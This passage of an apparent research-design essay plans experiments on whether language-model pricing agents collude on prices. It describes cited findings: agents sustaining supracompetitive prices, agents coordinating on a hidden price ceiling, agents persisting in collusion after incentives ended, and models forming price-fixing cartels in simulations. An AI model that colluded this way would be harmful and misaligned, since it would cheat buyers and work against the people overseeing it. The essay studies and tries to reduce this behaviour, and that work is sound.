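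Lee's data also suggest an explanation other than fear of a price war. Prices may have stayed high partly because nobody kept undercutting. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, both above the monopoly price. The sellers lowered their prices during the first 30 rounds and then almost stopped reacting to each other. When a rival newly undercut them after that, they cut their own price in the next round only about a fifth of the time. If this explanation is right, one persistent rival could end the arrangement. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, found some support for this. Adding an active seller lowered prices more than either a warning in the agents' instructions or a simulated system of damages.

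The number of sellers also affects prices. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, used an open reasoning model and found prices 22% above the competitive level with two sellers, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. The way companies deploy the agents matters too. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, by Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), prices stayed high when agents read the full price history and set a new price every round, but fell towards the competitive level when agents read summaries and chose a range of prices every 25 rounds.

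Only one of these studies directly compared markets with and without messages between sellers. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025), five sellers and five buyers, all language-model agents, traded metal with a competitive price of $90. There were ten sessions of each kind. Sellers that could exchange messages kept asking for more than $90, while the others stopped doing so after the tenth of 30 rounds. But the difference between the prices buyers paid, $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without, was within the margin of error. The sellers that exchanged messages also made less profit on average, perhaps because the buyers could refuse to trade.

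There is thus good evidence that pricing agents often keep prices above the competitive level, and that some models do so without a channel. It is much less certain how much removing the channel helps, because the only direct comparison was small and used GPT-4.1, now an old model.

### Design A: 120 simulated markets

In design A, five agents sell identical headphones that cost them $10 a pair, and simulated buyers always buy from the cheapest seller. The researcher picks each seller's model at random from those of several companies. All sellers can see a public price board, and in a random half of the markets they also have a private channel. A market counts as high-priced if its lowest price averages at least $11 over the last 50 of 200 rounds. The researcher fixes this definition before the first run.

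If each seller uses 2,000 tokens per round, one market uses 5 × 200 × 2,000 = 2 million tokens, which cost $10 at $5 per million. Sixty markets with the channel and 60 without together use 240 million tokens and cost $1,200.

Suppose the channel raises the share of high-priced markets from 20% to 45%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs about

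n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.45 × 0.55 + 0.20 × 0.80) / (0.45 − 0.20)² ≈ 51

markets. The value 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. Running 60 leaves room for a few that crash, and if none do, the chance of detection rises to about 86%.

Longer runs would add almost no independent evidence, because Lee found that prices in different parts of the same run were very similar.

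The cost depends on the model. At the June 2026 prices in Contrary Research's *Token Costs Threaten Frontier Lab Dominance*, the same number of tokens would cost about $4,800 on Claude Fable 5 and $42 on DeepSeek V4 Flash, assuming a quarter of them were output. The cheap version is useful only if its sellers behave like frontier agents, which can be tested by running a few markets with each model. Markets with a channel will also cost more than those without one, because the agents have to read each other's messages.

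The assumed rates of 45% and 20% are the weakest part of the calculation. When Garra repeated Fish and colleagues' two-seller experiment with a cheaper model, prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of markets under one set of instructions and in 29% under the other. Keppo and colleagues' results suggest that five sellers may collude less often without a channel. A pilot with ten markets per condition would cost $200 and give a rough estimate of the actual rates. If the true fall were only from 45% to 35%, the researcher would need about 373 markets per condition, at a cost of about $7,500. Even that is affordable, and affordability is the main advantage of a simulation.

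"Removing" a channel can mean that the agents never had one or that they lost it after using it, and the two may have different effects. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studied pairs of agents that checked each other's work and were rewarded for accepting it. Once the agents had learned to approve unverified work, they kept doing so even when told that the reward had stopped. Wiping all of their memory ended the collusion in every case, but wiping only part of it often did not. Sellers that remember agreeing on $15 could likewise keep charging it without a channel, though the study didn't involve pricing. Running another 60 markets in which the channel closes after round 100 would test this and cost $600.

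Two more additions would help explain a high price. In some extra markets, a scripted seller could undercut the others from round 150. If the other sellers respond with a price war, the threat of one may be keeping prices up. If they ignore it and lose their customers, inertia is the more likely cause. A few markets with random agents, as in the laptop shop, would check that the result depends on the agents' behaviour.

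### Design B: a laboratory with human buyers

The buyers in design A follow a formula. Real people may wait for a better price, or refuse a bad one out of annoyance even though they want the product. Either reaction could make collusion unprofitable.

In design B, ten people each receive $30, which they can spend on headphones or keep. Five volunteers own the shops and keep the profits, and each has an agent that sets the price. A two-hour session has 40 three-minute rounds. A much shorter session could end before prices settle, which often took up to 30 rounds in Lee's markets. At the end, a random draw picks one round, and only that round's purchases are carried out, much as Project Deal honoured one of its parallel markets. The agents can reach nothing outside the laboratory.

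A buyer can pay up to $30 for headphones that would cost about $10 in a competitive market, so each buyer can lose at most $20 to collusion, and that money comes from the researcher. The payment system should reject prices below $10, since the sellers in two of Lee's GPT markets ended up charging less than their costs. Buyers need to know before they consent that the agents may coordinate. This may make them more suspicious than ordinary shoppers, but equally so in sessions with and without the channel.

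Because the headphones are identical, the competitive price is about $10 whatever the buyers' tastes. This makes the result easier to interpret, since nobody knows how much these ten people want headphones and the researcher therefore can't calculate a monopoly price.

The owners should write their own instructions, because pressure from a principal can change the outcome. In Agrawal and colleagues' auctions, a chief executive threatened in a message to decommission sellers that did not keep their profit margins up. The average trade price rose from $90.52 to $96.26 and stayed at about $96 even when the sellers knew an overseer was reading their messages. An owner who stands to lose an afternoon's profit may apply similar pressure without meaning to encourage collusion.

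Each session costs $300 for the buyers' budgets, which also cover the headphones and the shops' profits. If all 15 participants receive $15 for their time, the total is $525. Forty sessions, 20 with a channel and 20 without, would cost $21,000 before rent and staff and need 600 people. With that many sessions, the researcher could reliably detect a fall in the share of high-priced markets from 45% only if the share dropped to about 9% or less. The average price paid is a better main outcome because it uses more information than classifying each market as high-priced or not. The researcher could reliably detect a difference in average price of about 0.9 standard deviations.

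### Design C: a small live market

Design C uses real shops. Agents have run real businesses before, but those projects don't answer this question. In Project Vend, Anthropic had a Claude agent run a small shop, and the agents added later, including a "CEO", were its colleagues rather than its competitors. In Andon Labs' benchmark *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI systems compete to make the most profit from their own real businesses, but the online shops shown on its page had made between zero and four sales each. That is too few to measure price competition, so design C needs established shops with regular customers.

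A market here might consist of four shops in one town that sell the same phone accessories and whose owners have agreed to take part for six weeks. Because the customers have not agreed to take part, the payment system blocks any price more than 5% above the shop's usual one. A customer who buys a $20 phone case therefore pays at most $1 extra. A ceiling at the usual price would protect customers completely but would also hide any price rise.

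The agents shouldn't be told about the price ceiling, because they could coordinate on it. Some agents in Bichler and colleagues' study repeatedly returned to the highest allowed price and encouraged their rivals to price just below it. Agents in a live market may still discover the ceiling when the payment system rejects a price, so the logs should include rejected prices.

A ceiling doesn't protect the sellers. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) describes an earlier experiment on customers who had recently bought something that the shop later discounted. Those who were shown deeper discounts ordered 14.8% less over the next 28 months. A shop whose agent suddenly cuts prices could therefore lose some of its best customers long after the trial ends. Limits on the size of each cut would help, and the agreement with the owners should specify who pays for later losses. Xie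 also describes a trial of personalised prices in which more than 60% of customers got a lower price but customers as a group were worse off. Design C should therefore give everybody the same price.

The most important restriction is that no market in design C should have a private channel. If competing shops knowingly let their agents agree on prices, the owners could be breaking the law, whatever the researcher's purpose. The trial can compare agents that see only public prices with owners who set prices themselves. This would test whether prices stay reasonable without a channel, but not how much a channel affects them.

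If each market needs $2,000 for its four sellers and $6,000 for set-up and supervision, a budget of $100,000 pays for 12 markets. With six markets per condition, only a very large difference, of at least 1.6 standard deviations, would be likely to be detected. Towns also differ in ways that simulated markets don't, which makes small effects even harder to detect.

### Comparing the designs

| | A: simulation | B: closed laboratory | C: live market |
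|---|---|---|---|
| What is real | The agents | The agents, buyers, goods and small profits | The shops, customers, goods and competition |
| Who can be harmed | Nobody outside the simulation | Buyers, by up to $20 of the money they were given; owners, who may earn nothing | Customers, within the ceiling; sellers, perhaps after the trial |
| What is recorded | Every prompt, message, note, price and sale | The same, plus owners' instructions and buyers' choices and refusals | Agents' inputs and actions, owners' interventions, rejected prices and sales without customers' names |
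| Independent markets | 120 for $1,200 | 40 for $21,000, plus rent and staff | 12 for about $100,000 |
| Who could repeat it | Anyone with access to the same models | A university with a laboratory for economic experiments | A team with willing sellers and legal advice, but in different shops |
| Conclusion it permits | The channel does or does not raise prices among these agents in this game | The effect does or does not persist when people can refuse to buy | Prices set by agents without a channel were or were not much higher in these shops than prices set by owners |

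The designs are best run in this order partly because C costs much more than A, but mainly because each design can show whether the next is worth the risk. Before moving to B, the researcher should have found the channel's effect with models from more than one company and with more than one wording of the instructions, and confirmed that the monitor catches secret deals planted in the logs. The simulation also gives a first estimate of how much prices vary between markets, which determines the number of sessions B needs.

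If the simulated prices are high both with and without the channel, closing the channel is a poor remedy, and B should test a different one, such as adding a seller. If prices are low in both conditions, there is no reason to recruit 600 people until a new model gives a different result.

Design B should lead to C only if it shows that people's losses without the channel are small enough for the ceiling to control, and only if staff have practised stopping a market. If human buyers break up the collusion by refusing to pay the high prices, the live trial may not be worth running. If they pay without noticing, there is a stronger case for testing a remedy in real shops, but also a greater need for close supervision.

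### When a live result is a surprise

Suppose all four shops in one town reach the price ceiling within a day, which never happened in the simulation. The researcher should pause the agents, restore the usual prices and look for something the simulated agents never saw. The logs might show that a supplier emailed all four shops that morning to announce higher wholesale prices. The agents may have raised prices only to cover the higher costs, or they may have used the email as a signal to raise prices together.

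The researcher can't distinguish these explanations with twelve live markets, but can with a simulation. The researcher can give the email to the sellers in half of 120 new simulated markets and leave the sellers' actual costs unchanged in all of them. If prices rise only where the sellers received the email, the email worked as a signal. If prices don't rise in either group, the simulation is missing something that matters in the real shops, and its other results deserve less trust.

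Not every odd price justifies this, so it helps to agree in advance on a few events that will stop the trial, such as prices staying at the ceiling for a week in several markets, or any contact between agents outside the public board. A surprise in people's behaviour should be studied back in the laboratory instead. For example, if owners begin overruling their agents whenever a rival cuts its price, simulated owners would probably be a poor guide to their reasons.

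### When deployment comes first

With recruitment, legal advice and ethical approval, the full sequence could easily take more than a year. Models change much faster. In June 2026, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. By September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* had reported that those three newer models did not collude in any of four games against each other. Four games are too few to be reassuring, but Fable 5 would have been outdated by the time a live trial planned around it in June ended.

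Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, have adopted generative AI for pricing. Where agents already set prices, researchers can learn more by studying those markets than by running a new live trial, which adds risk. Lee cites a study that did this for older pricing software at German petrol stations. In places with only two competing stations, profit margins rose after both had adopted the software, but not when only one had. The stations chose when to adopt it, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but it covers real customers and prices.

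The owner of an online marketplace can run a better test. If sellers' agents can already message one another privately, the owner can close that channel in a random selection of product categories and compare prices there with prices in the rest. Closing a channel is much less likely to harm customers than opening one, so the owner need not complete designs A and B first. The agents should keep their memories in some of the closed categories and start afresh in others, because agents that remember an agreed price may keep charging it after the channel closes. Simulations with the same models and instructions as the marketplace can run at the same time to help explain the results.
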